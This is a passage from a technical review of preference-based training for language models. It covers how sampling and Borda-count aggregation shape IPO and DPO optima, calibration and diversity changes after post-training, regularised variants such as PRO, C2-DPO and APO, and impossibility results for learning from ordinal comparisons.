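*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* derives its main results for IPO, the loss with a bounded margin. If responses for comparison come independently from a distribution ν, the IPO optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(w(y)/β)

where w(y) is the average rate at which y beats a response drawn from ν, counting a draw of y itself as half a win. In the example with a uniform reference, A is the most probable response only if C makes up less than one ninth of the sampled responses. Otherwise B gains more from its easy wins over C than A gains from its narrow majorities.

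The paper proves that this problem is general. No fixed sampling distribution ensures that IPO gives the highest probability to the response that a majority prefers to every other, when one exists. For some preferences with a consistent majority order, changing the sampling distribution can move the best response to any rank except the last. But for any set of preferences with a majority winner, some sampling distribution ranks the winner first. The constructions in the proof sample good responses more often, as a well-trained model tends to do.

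Sampling good responses more often can also reduce variety. Changes in sampling don't affect the ranking if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that a response's win rate over a distant rival is at least as high as the win rates between neighbours. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property. But under a further condition on the win rates, sampling high-ranked responses more often increases the differences between their log-probabilities, so the policy becomes more concentrated. If developers repeatedly train on the policy's own samples and also update the reference, the policy's entropy can collapse. If preferences are cyclic, the policy can oscillate instead. The paper finds similar behaviour for DPO.

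### Borda counts and hidden context

When all pairs are equally common, a voting rule from the eighteenth century describes the ranking that Bradley-Terry training produces. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average rate at which a response beats the others. To see why, set the derivative of the loss with respect to r_i to zero:

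sum over j of σ(r_i - r_j) = sum over j of (rate at which i beats j)

The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, so the order of the scores must match the order of the average win rates. In the example, B wins 70% of its comparisons on average, A 55% and C 25%, which is the order in the first row of the table. For DPO with an informative reference, the theorem determines the order of the log-ratios, not of the probabilities.

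Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or an unrecorded labelling instruction. Their theorem means that training combines all such influences by Borda count, whether or not the developer intended it.

A Borda count doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which seriously harms the few who need it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a numerical example. A 90% majority slightly prefers y₂ to y₁, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The other 10% find y₂ offensive, with rewards of -10 for y₂ and 0.5 for y₁.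 The average reward is -0.1 for y₂ and 0.5 for y₁, but y₂ still wins 56% of the comparisons if each group follows Bradley-Terry.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited labels on every pair. Ratings of how strongly people feel could supply the missing information. Comparisons do give the right order if the hidden context affects all responses in the same random way, but a grant that matters only to poorer students violates this condition.

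Borda counts also give annotators a reason to lie. In the example, if the 55% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate over C would fall from 95% to 40%, and its Borda count from 70% to 42.5%. C's Borda count would rise to 52.5%, leaving A first with 55%.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. They tested the method on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for models trained on the two parts separately, but only 53% for a model trained on both.

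The score distributions also helped avoid harmful responses. On prompts designed to bypass safety training, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful response higher 25% of the time. A distributional model that compared responses by the low end of their score distributions did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But a wide distribution doesn't prove that annotators fall into camps. The method also treats random inconsistency as hidden context, and the theorem on anonymous labels implies that distinguishing inconsistency from camps for a given pair requires further assumptions or other data.

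### Calibrated reward ensembles

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward functions and giving each a weight, instead of combining everyone's preferences into one score. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the reward functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. Each reward function produces its own policy. The developer can show users responses from every policy, let users choose a policy, or draw one at random for each request.

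An ensemble of reward functions can reproduce win rates that no single set of scores fits. In the three-response example, three reward functions, one for each ranking, match every win rate exactly when weighted 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, while the Bradley-Terry fit is off by 16 percentage points on each pair.

Pairwise calibration still doesn't determine the output distribution. Halpern and colleagues point out that many different mixtures of preferences produce the same win rates, and they aim to find any one that fits. A second ensemble also matches every win rate in the example. It gives weight 0.50 to the ranking A > B > C, 0.05 to A > C > B, and 0.45 to B > C > A. If each policy always gives its favourite response and the developer draws policies by weight, the first ensemble produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the second with probabilities 0.55, 0.45 and 0.

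Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known win rates. An approximately calibrated ensemble can be small, because a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average squared error of ε. They also prove that one can remove extreme reward functions with a limited increase in error. This guarantee is weak when annotators disagree a lot, because it defines "extreme" relative to the disagreement rate of the best possible single reward function. In the example, the best ranking disagrees with annotators 32% of the time and the worst 68%, so a cutoff of three times the best rate, or 96%, would exclude no reward functions.

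In practice, they build the ensemble step by step, training each new reward model on the remaining calibration error. The resulting ensembles had a lower error than the best possible deterministic reward function, but that is a weak baseline because a deterministic function predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. In the example, the best such function would have a mean squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.025 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. The method also treats every split vote as a mixture of firm views. If trained on the random-choice population from the start of this section, it would split its weight 60-40 between two camps, even though no one in that population holds a firm view.

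## Measuring confidence and variety before and after training

Many papers report that preference training makes language models overconfident or less varied. These reports are based on at least four different measurements, which can move in opposite directions in the same model.

### Four measurements of one model

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" 50% of the time, "It's Canberra" 40% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time.

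String entropy treats these as three outcomes and is 1.36 bits here. To estimate it, one samples responses, sums the token log-probabilities of each, and averages the negated sums.

Answer spread is the entropy after grouping sampled responses by meaning. The two ways of saying "Canberra" have a joint probability of 0.9, so the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Stories and essays don't sort neatly into groups, so researchers often use the average distance between their embeddings instead. Embeddings are vectors that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

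Option probability requires a question with a fixed list of answers, such as A to D. It is the model's probability for one letter divided by the total for all the listed letters. The division discards that total, the group mass, which is the probability that the model replies with a letter at all. For open questions, one can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

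Stated confidence is a figure in the response, such as "I'm 80% sure". The model's arithmetic doesn't force this figure to agree with the other three. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts whose options should be equally likely, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some of these prompts, the gap between the top logits exceeded 14 nats, which means odds of more than a million to one.

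A pairwise loss contains only the log-probabilities of the exact strings in each pair. It therefore acts directly on the terms of string entropy, but not on the entropy itself. It acts directly on option probabilities if the paired responses are the option letters. If the responses contain statements of confidence, the loss changes how often the model writes "80%", but it doesn't depend on whether those answers are right 80% of the time. Answer spread changes only through changes in the probabilities of individual strings.

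### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

sum over bins of (share of questions in the bin) × |accuracy - average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.95 and it gets 48 right, which is 80%. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.60 and it gets 22 right, which is 55%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

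A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. This model is right on 70% of the questions, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.70, its ECE would be zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.64 for the original model and 0.50 for the version that always gives 0.70.

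### Calibration error in four released models

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured option probabilities in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their 2,000 test questions covered general knowledge, medicine and school science. They credit OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with the first observation that a model was poorly calibrated after RLHF. The table gives each model's ECE before and after two repairs.

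| Model | As released | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning on correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, chosen to minimise ECE on separate questions. It leaves the model's top answers unchanged, and here it removed 42% to 60% of the error. If alignment had multiplied all of a calibrated model's log-odds by the same factor, as double counting does, one temperature would have removed nearly all the error. Instead, 6 to 11 points remained, so probably either the distortion varied between questions or the models were not well calibrated before alignment.

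The other repair was to fine-tune each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter as the target. Which repair ranks higher depends on the measure. Fine-tuning does much better in the table, but temperature scaling did better on all four models by classwise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all four options instead of only the top one. For Olmo 2, changing the number of bins from 10 to 14 also put temperature scaling ahead on ordinary ECE, at 4.9% against 5.9%. But on a science test that neither repair had used, Olmo 2's error was 11.6% after temperature scaling and 2.3% after fine-tuning.

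Xiao and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to preference collapse, which they argue carries over from preference pairs to multiple-choice questions. Their experiments show that the miscalibration can be repaired, but are weak evidence that preference collapse causes it. The researchers chose the four models because they were poorly calibrated, and left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. Other developers had trained all four, so the researchers controlled neither the preference pairs nor β. One of the models, Vicuna, may not have had any preference training. The main text lists it as an RLHF model, but the appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is supervised training.

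### Three ways of training Qwen3-4B

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) controlled more of the process. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 benchmark examples for 1,600 steps in three separate runs, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO at β = 0.05, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer option on four benchmarks, and as the probability of "Yes" when the model evaluated its own answer on the other three. The table gives averages over all seven.

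| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |

ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC, although according to the abstract both methods "degraded confidence reliability". Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because on the TriviaQA benchmark DPO lowered ECE from 25.5% to 17.2% while also lowering accuracy from 54.2% to 53.3%.

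The experiment started from Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through GRPO and was extremely confident, so the results don't show what DPO does to a well-calibrated model. Before DPO, the model's average confidence on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was 1.000 in nine of the ten bins, although accuracy in those bins ranged from 65% to nearly 100%.

The design of the pairs matters even more. For questions with fixed options, the preferred response was the correct label and the rejected response was a wrong label chosen at random. If the model can't tell a set of questions apart, and each has k options of which option i is correct with probability q_i, then i beats j in a share q_i/(k - 1) of the pairs and j beats i in a share q_j/(k - 1), so the odds are q_i to q_j. The judge who waits to see whether it rains produces the same win rates, so the DPO optimum is again perfectly calibrated at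 β = 1 with a reference that gives all options equal probability. At β = 0.05, training raises these odds to the power 20. With two options and the same reference, an answer that is right 55% of the time gets a probability of 98.2%, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 99.97%. The actual reference was the overconfident starting model, whose own odds multiply these. Supervised fine-tuning on the same labels has its minimum at π(i) = q_i, with no β and no reference. Much of the gap between 3.4% and 11.7% could therefore come from the choice of β and reference rather than from the use of pairs.

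The self-evaluation results fit this explanation. In each pair, the correct verdict, "Yes" or "No", was preferred to the wrong one, so the same formula applies. With an exponent of 20, the probability of "Yes" should be close to 0 for answers that are right less than half the time and close to 1 for the rest. On TriviaQA, the DPO model's confidence was 0.00 in a bin with 27% accuracy, 0.29 at 42% and 1.00 at 62%. Before training, confidence jumped at much lower accuracy, from 0.23 at 24% to 0.98 at 34%. Xie and colleagues remark on this shift towards 50%, which also occurred under GRPO. GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, so the RLHF formula also predicts a jump at roughly 50%.

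For the open questions in TriviaQA and the school mathematics set GSM8K, the rejected response was an empty string. These pairs never compare a correct answer with a wrong one, so the probability of wrong answers depends on the optimiser. Because the empty string is always rejected, no finite margin minimises the loss. Nearly all of DPO's average drop in AUROC came from GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. But AUROC rose on TriviaQA, which also used empty strings, so these pairs explain at most part of the drop. Using wrong answers sampled from the model as the rejected responses would have been a more informative test.

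### Variety at each stage of training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety of meaning by the distance between the responses' embeddings.

Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety in both versions of the model, but DPO removed much more from Instruct, which answers directly, than from Think, which writes out its reasoning first. In Think, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety, DPO removed another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In Instruct, supervised fine-tuning removed 38%, DPO another 23 points, and reinforcement learning another 5. DPO therefore removed 37% of the variety left after supervised fine-tuning in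 Instruct, compared with 11% in Think.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the state of each model before DPO. They argue that Think, which had learned from the outputs of only two other models, was already so uniform that preferred and rejected responses both lay near its most probable output and produced small gradients. But at the start of training, the DPO gradient gives every pair the same weight, wherever its responses lie, so the explanation works only if the gradients of the two responses nearly cancel. The preference data also differed, because Instruct's pairs included multi-turn conversations and additional comparisons judged by a GPT model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pairs from that of the starting model.

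On story prompts, wording became more varied after training, but meaning became less varied. A measure of how many different word sequences appear rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On GSM8K, the base model was right in 56% of single attempts and Think in 93%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct responses only. Of the original loss, 83% remained for following precise instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% for two programming benchmarks. The remaining loss matters in practice because sampling 16 answers and taking the most common one helps only if the errors differ. This procedure added 24 points to the base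 model's accuracy on GSM8K and 0.4 points to Think's, although Think had little room to improve.

Models trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93% of the variety but scored only 50% to 61% on GSM8K.

In other measurements, preference training accounts for more of the lost variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all of a model's answers had the same meaning on 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. That is desirable if the shared answer is right, but in the Olmo 3 experiments, taking the most common of 16 answers lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA for every model because the most common answer was often the misconception. A loss of variety is not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning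 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match.

### How much annotators favour typical text

Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of typicality bias on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and estimated α, the weight of log π_ref(y) in the annotators' scores. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero. However, equally correct responses can still differ in clarity and organisation. A base model tends to assign higher probability to clear, well-organised text, so part of α may reflect qualities that readers have good reason to value.

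Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula 1 + α/β for the exponent on the reference probabilities assumes that α multiplies the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of equal length L, the exponent is therefore 1 + α/(Lβ). At β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, this gives 2.1 for five tokens and 1.03 for 200. Without the adjustment for length, the exponent would be 6.7, which would eliminate almost all variety among equally good responses. The measured bias could sharpen the distribution over short answers considerably, but its direct effect on long ones through this formula is small.

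In the same paper, measured variety depended strongly on the prompt. Several chat models had an average diversity score of 30 out of 100 when asked for one joke at a time, 59 when asked for five jokes at once, and 63 when asked for five jokes with their probabilities. A model that scores low on the usual prompt may therefore still be able to produce the missing responses, and a comparison before and after training has to use the same prompts.

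### Isolating the effect of the pairs

A released chat model differs from its base model in much more than preference training. Its developers have usually also changed the prompt format and fine-tuned it on example answers, and they have often added reinforcement learning. Repetition can also come from the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Outsiders can rarely repeat the preference stage by itself. According to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

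A small experiment could isolate the effect of the pairs. It would start from a supervised model with calibrated option probabilities and train copies of it on one fixed set of pairs, each a correct option against a random wrong one. Only β and the reference would differ between runs. The odds formula predicts the result in advance. For two-option questions on which the better answer is right 60% of the time, the model's confidence in that answer should be:

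| β | Loss without a reference | Starting model as reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 69.2% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.98% |

Two quite different settings should both end at 69.2%, which would test the theory. Because β also affects how fast the model learns, the researchers would need to save checkpoints and continue each run until confidence on held-out questions stopped changing. Before and after training, they would record the unnormalised probability of every option to see whether the model had become less likely to answer with a letter at all. They would also sample free-form answers to the same questions and ask the model to state its confidence, to see whether these change along with the option probabilities. A run with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred options would show how much of the change occurs without comparisons,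 and a DPO run with randomly swapped labels would show how much comes from further training alone.

A second set of runs would use ordinary chat pairs with no multiple-choice questions. The loss would then not directly constrain the probabilities of the answer options, so they could change only through shared parameters. If the model became overconfident in these runs but not in a supervised run on the preferred chat responses, that would support the claim that preference collapse spreads to questions outside the training data. If it became overconfident only when the pairs contained answer options and β was small, the exponent 1/β would be the more likely cause.

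## Adding the information that comparisons lack

Collecting more labels of the same kind cannot supply the information that comparisons lack. Earlier sections described several remedies that use different data or a different loss: comparing responses across groups, bounding the margin, putting the judge's rule into the loss, and collecting repeated labels and abstentions. Developers can also constrain the total probability of responses that nobody compared, ask annotators how much an improvement is worth, and train on questions with an answer key.

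### The part of the DPO loss that needs no labels

Suppose response i beats response j with probability p, and let u = s(i) - s(j), where s is β times the log-ratio, as before. The average DPO loss on this pair is -p log σ(u) - (1 - p) log σ(-u). Since log σ(u) - log σ(-u) = u, the loss is the same as

-(p - ½)u - ½[log σ(u) + log σ(-u)]

The first part contains the labels and is linear in u, so it separates into one term for i and one for j. The second part doesn't contain p. It is smallest at u = 0, so it pulls the odds between the two responses back towards their reference value.

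Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, prove that the whole loss splits in this way. If the two responses in each pair come independently from a distribution μ, the DPO loss has the same gradient as

-β × (average over y of v(y) log π(y)) + ½ × (average over pairs of KL(½ ‖ σ(s(y₁) - s(y₂))))

Here v(y) is the rate at which y beats a response drawn from μ, minus one half. The KL divergence compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability σ(s(y₁) - s(y₂)). The first term raises responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers the others. It needs only one number per response, so it also works with thumbs-up ratings or numerical scores. The second term, the regulariser, needs no labels.

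A developer could therefore apply the regulariser to responses that annotators never saw. Ordinary DPO computes both terms on the labelled pairs only, and Guo and colleagues argue that this is why it leaves total probabilities free. They work out what happens if the regulariser covers every possible response, with a weight α. At the optimum, if one exists, every response y satisfies

α × (average over y' of [σ(s(y) - s(y')) - ½]) = (μ̂(y)/μ(y)) × v̂(y)

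where μ̂(y) is the share of y in the dataset and v̂(y) is its observed value of v(y). For an unlabelled response the right side is zero. The left side increases with s(y), so only one value of s(y) solves the equation, and every unlabelled response must have that value. All of them therefore have the same ratio to the reference, π(y)/π_ref(y) = C. Labelled responses that win more than half of their comparisons end above C, and those that win less than half end below it.

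So the unlabelled responses keep the same odds relative to one another as under the reference model, and the total probability of each group is fixed. The extra information comes from assuming that the reference model is accurate for responses nobody has judged.

### Treating all unseen responses as one

Computing the full regulariser would require the probability of every possible response. Guo and colleagues avoid this by treating all unseen responses as a single one, which they call the hyper response. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which DPO already computes. They prove that this grouping changes neither the optimal probabilities of the labelled responses nor the total for the unseen ones. The grouping does not determine how that total is divided among the unseen responses. The resulting method is proximalized preference optimization (PRO).

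For preference pairs, one version of PRO is DPO on a larger dataset. This version draws each response from the labelled ones with probability η and otherwise uses the hyper response, and it counts every comparison with the hyper response as a tie. These ties connect all the responses in the comparison graph. They also make the best margin finite when the labels for a pair all favour the same response.

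The ties also weaken the effect of the real preferences. Suppose that two responses, w and l, each have a reference probability of 0.2, all other responses share the remaining 0.6, and β is 1. If w wins 90% of the comparisons, DPO makes w 9 times as likely as l. PRO makes it 5.8 times as likely at η = 0.9 and only 2.3 times as likely at η = 0.5, where w has a probability of 0.29 and l has 0.13.

Grouping also determines much less about long responses than about short ones. If the two labelled responses together have a probability of 10^-30, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one before and after training, and a single unseen response could gain nearly all of that probability. Guo and colleagues argue that the fixed total stops any single unseen response from gaining probability indefinitely, but in this case the limit is almost one. In the experiment in which DPO made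 models refuse less often, the hyper response would include nearly all the other refusals and all the harmful answers, and PRO's loss would not determine the balance between them. The loss would keep the combined probability of the two labelled refusals from falling much, which may reduce how much probability similar text loses.

### Constraints on the labelled pair

Several other methods restrict the absolute probabilities of w and l. The simplest adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, -λ log π(w). A variant called DPOP penalises the policy only if π(w) falls below its reference value.

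Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, start from the observation that minimising the DPO loss gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. Their method, later renamed C2-DPO, adds a second equation:

φ(π(w)) + φ(π(l)) = φ(π_ref(w)) + φ(π_ref(l))

With φ(x) = x, the total probability of the pair stays fixed, so the preferred response w can gain only the probability that the rejected response l loses. With φ(x) = log x, the product of the two probabilities stays fixed instead. Asadi and colleagues prove that, for any increasing or decreasing φ, w ends above its reference probability and l ends below its own. In training, they add a penalty for violating the equation, such as the squared difference between its two sides.

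D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, object that the preferred response isn't always worth imitating. If the model usually writes better answers than either response in the pair, raising the probability of the winner may make the model worse. They propose two losses and leave the choice to the developer:

- APO-zero, -σ(s(w)) + σ(s(l)), raises the winner and lowers the loser. It suits data that are better than the model's own output.
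- APO-down, σ(s(w)) - σ(s(w) - s(l)), lowers both and lowers the loser more. It suits data that are worse.

In the example with reference probabilities of 0.2, the DPO loss is the same for the probabilities (0.36, 0.04) and (0.0009, 0.0001) because both pairs have a ratio of 9 to 1. The table shows how the other methods differ at these two points. It gives the value of each added term, or the whole loss for the two APO methods. Lower values are better, and values are comparable only within a row.

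| Method | (0.36, 0.04) | (0.0009, 0.0001) | Best point at 9 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRO, ties with unseen responses | 0.34 | 5.63 | (0.474, 0.053) |
| Supervised term | 1.02 | 7.01 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| DPOP penalty | 0 | 5.40 | any with π(w) ≥ 0.2 |
| C2-DPO, same total | 0 | 35.9 | (0.36, 0.04) |
| C2-DPO, same product | 1.04 | 169 | (0.6, 0.067) |
| APO-zero | -0.476 | -0.004 | (0.6, 0.067) |
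| APO-down | -0.257 | -0.896 | approaches (0, 0) |

All the methods except APO-down penalise the second point, where the pair has lost nearly all its probability. Only the constraint that preserves the pair's total probability selects (0.36, 0.04) exactly. Fisch and colleagues' added KL term would also give the pair a total of 0.4, because it returns group masses to their reference values. PRO's best point is the one a table model would reach by gradient descent from the reference.

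The annotators' comparisons give no reason to prefer any of these choices over the others. The supervised term puts all the probability on the pair, even though some other responses may be better. APO-zero doesn't fit vote shares either once the ratio can change. If w wins with probability p, APO-zero's average loss is (2p - 1)(σ(s(l)) - σ(s(w))), so the optimum puts all the probability on w whether its majority is 51% or 99%.

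The constraint on the product can be impossible to satisfy. At β = 0.1, a 90% preference requires a ratio of 9^10 to 1. Keeping the product fixed would then require π(w) to be about 11,800, but a probability can't exceed 1, so training has to trade off the penalty against the DPO loss. This problem is less likely for long responses, whose probabilities have much more room to grow. But for long responses, every method in the table controls the probabilities of only two exact strings, and probability can still shift among the other responses.

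### Results for these methods

Guo and colleagues aligned Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset with β = 0.1. During DPO training, responses became much longer and the win rate against the preferred responses fell. Under PRO, both stayed close to their first measurements. They also trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with several values of β and reported each method's best results:

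| Benchmark | DPO | PRO for pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| MT-Bench, conversation score | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 19.2% | 29.0% |
| ARC, school science | 61.8% | 61.3% |

PRO did clearly better than the other method at following precise instructions, and the two were close on some other tests. PRO can be sensitive to its extra setting, α. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desired responses from a dataset with separate good and bad labels, PRO's win rate was 5.6% with its initial settings and 57.2% with α raised to 17.5.

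Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, the version of their method that preserves the product scored above DPO, DPOP and Cal-DPO (which pulls the rewards of the two responses towards fixed targets). It also did better against DPO than the version that preserves the total, even though the total determines the group mass. Asadi and colleagues remark that the best models usually come from raising the probability of some unseen answers. If so, keeping every group at its reference mass is a safe default but may not be what a developer should want.

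D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. They scored the models on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives each run's largest improvement among 18 checkpoints, in percentage points.

| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Supervised only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other models' responses, mostly weaker | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 | -1.95 |
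| The model's own responses, judged by GPT-4-turbo | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 | 0.65 |
| The model's response and a minimal revision by GPT-4-turbo | 0.55 | 7.65 | -1.05 | 0.65 |
| The model's response and a separate one by GPT-4-turbo | -5.00 | -1.70 | -6.50 | 2.45 |

As D'Oosterlinck and colleagues predicted, APO-down did best when the preferred responses were mostly weaker than the model's own, and APO-zero did best with the revised pairs. The size of the advantage is less certain. On a later version of the benchmark, the best improvements from the revised pairs were 5.95 points for APO-zero and 5.05 for DPO. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by benchmark score also makes every method look better than it would in normal use.

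The last column comes from supervised training alone, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer adds a supervised term to DPO. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues list several papers that do this and point out that such methods cannot deliberately lower the winner's probability when the model already writes answers better than the winner. Guo and colleagues worry that the extra term may work against the purpose of preference training. All these experiments measured response quality, and none checked whether unseen responses ended up with appropriate probabilities.

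### What rankings cannot show

A preference label records which response is better, but not by how much. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style of the answers to two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but if the correction is worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2, the first model is far better.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that when each of two models is better on some prompts, no algorithm can always choose the right model using only ordinal labels, which record only which of two responses is better. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels would be identical no matter how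 many they collected, so any algorithm would choose the same model for both developers, and that model would be wrong for one of them.

The theorem assumes that a single developer has consistent preferences over whole models, so its result does not depend on disagreement among annotators. It also requires the algorithm to work for every possible set of feasible models. If a model could give the best response to every prompt, a ranking for each prompt would be enough and no trade-off would arise. Real training does involve trade-offs. In one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum found that 27 of 100 validation examples had a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss had fallen.

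Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, estimate how much worse a model chosen from comparisons can be than the best feasible one. They represent a pretrained model as a set of m strategies, which they call circuits, and training as learning which strategy to use for which query. The model cannot distinguish queries finely enough to use the best strategy for each one. Annotators compare the strategies' responses on every query, without error and as many times as the algorithm requires. Even then, for any pretrained model and any algorithm, there is a utility function under which the best feasible model is better than the chosen one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m.

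Suppose a model can't tell three queries apart, so it must use the same strategy, either direct or careful, for all of them. The direct strategy has utility 1 on the first two queries and 0 on the third, while the careful strategy has utility 0.9 on all three. The direct strategy wins two of the three comparisons, but the careful one has the higher total utility, 2.7 against 2. If the careful strategy's utility were instead 0.1 on every query, annotators would give the same labels, but the direct strategy would have the higher total, 2 against 0.3.

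Zhao and colleagues argue that this affects training for reasoning, because checking one's work is often unnecessary on a single problem but useful across many. They took 50 questions with two correct answers each, only one of which backtracked, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The test covers only half of the argument because it leaves out comparisons in which the direct answer is wrong, which a model that backtracks would win.

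### How far the impossibility results reach

Both impossibility theorems concern error-free labels, which don't show how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators' inconsistency provides this information, as long as the model's scores are the utilities the developer cares about. With enough repeated labels on linked pairs and a policy that can represent any distribution, the developer can then compute the optimal RLHF policy exactly.

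The assumption that noise measures utility is strong, though. Zhao and colleagues give a second theorem for annotators who follow the Luce choice rule, a form of Bradley-Terry, choosing i over j with probability u(i)/(u(i) + u(j)), where u is the utility. Multiplying all the utilities for one query by 100 changes no win rate, so the labels cannot show which queries matter most. Under this rule, the loss factor can grow in proportion to m.

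Even if the noise does measure utility, comparisons can't in practice show how much better a response is when annotators almost always prefer it. Suppose an improvement worth $0.20 wins 75% of comparisons. If the log-odds are proportional to value, an improvement worth $100 has log-odds of 549, so annotators would choose the worse response less than once in 10^238 comparisons. No dataset could distinguish this from an improvement worth $5, which would lose only about one comparison in 10^12. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection using a spelling correction and a medical correction, both of which would win almost every time.

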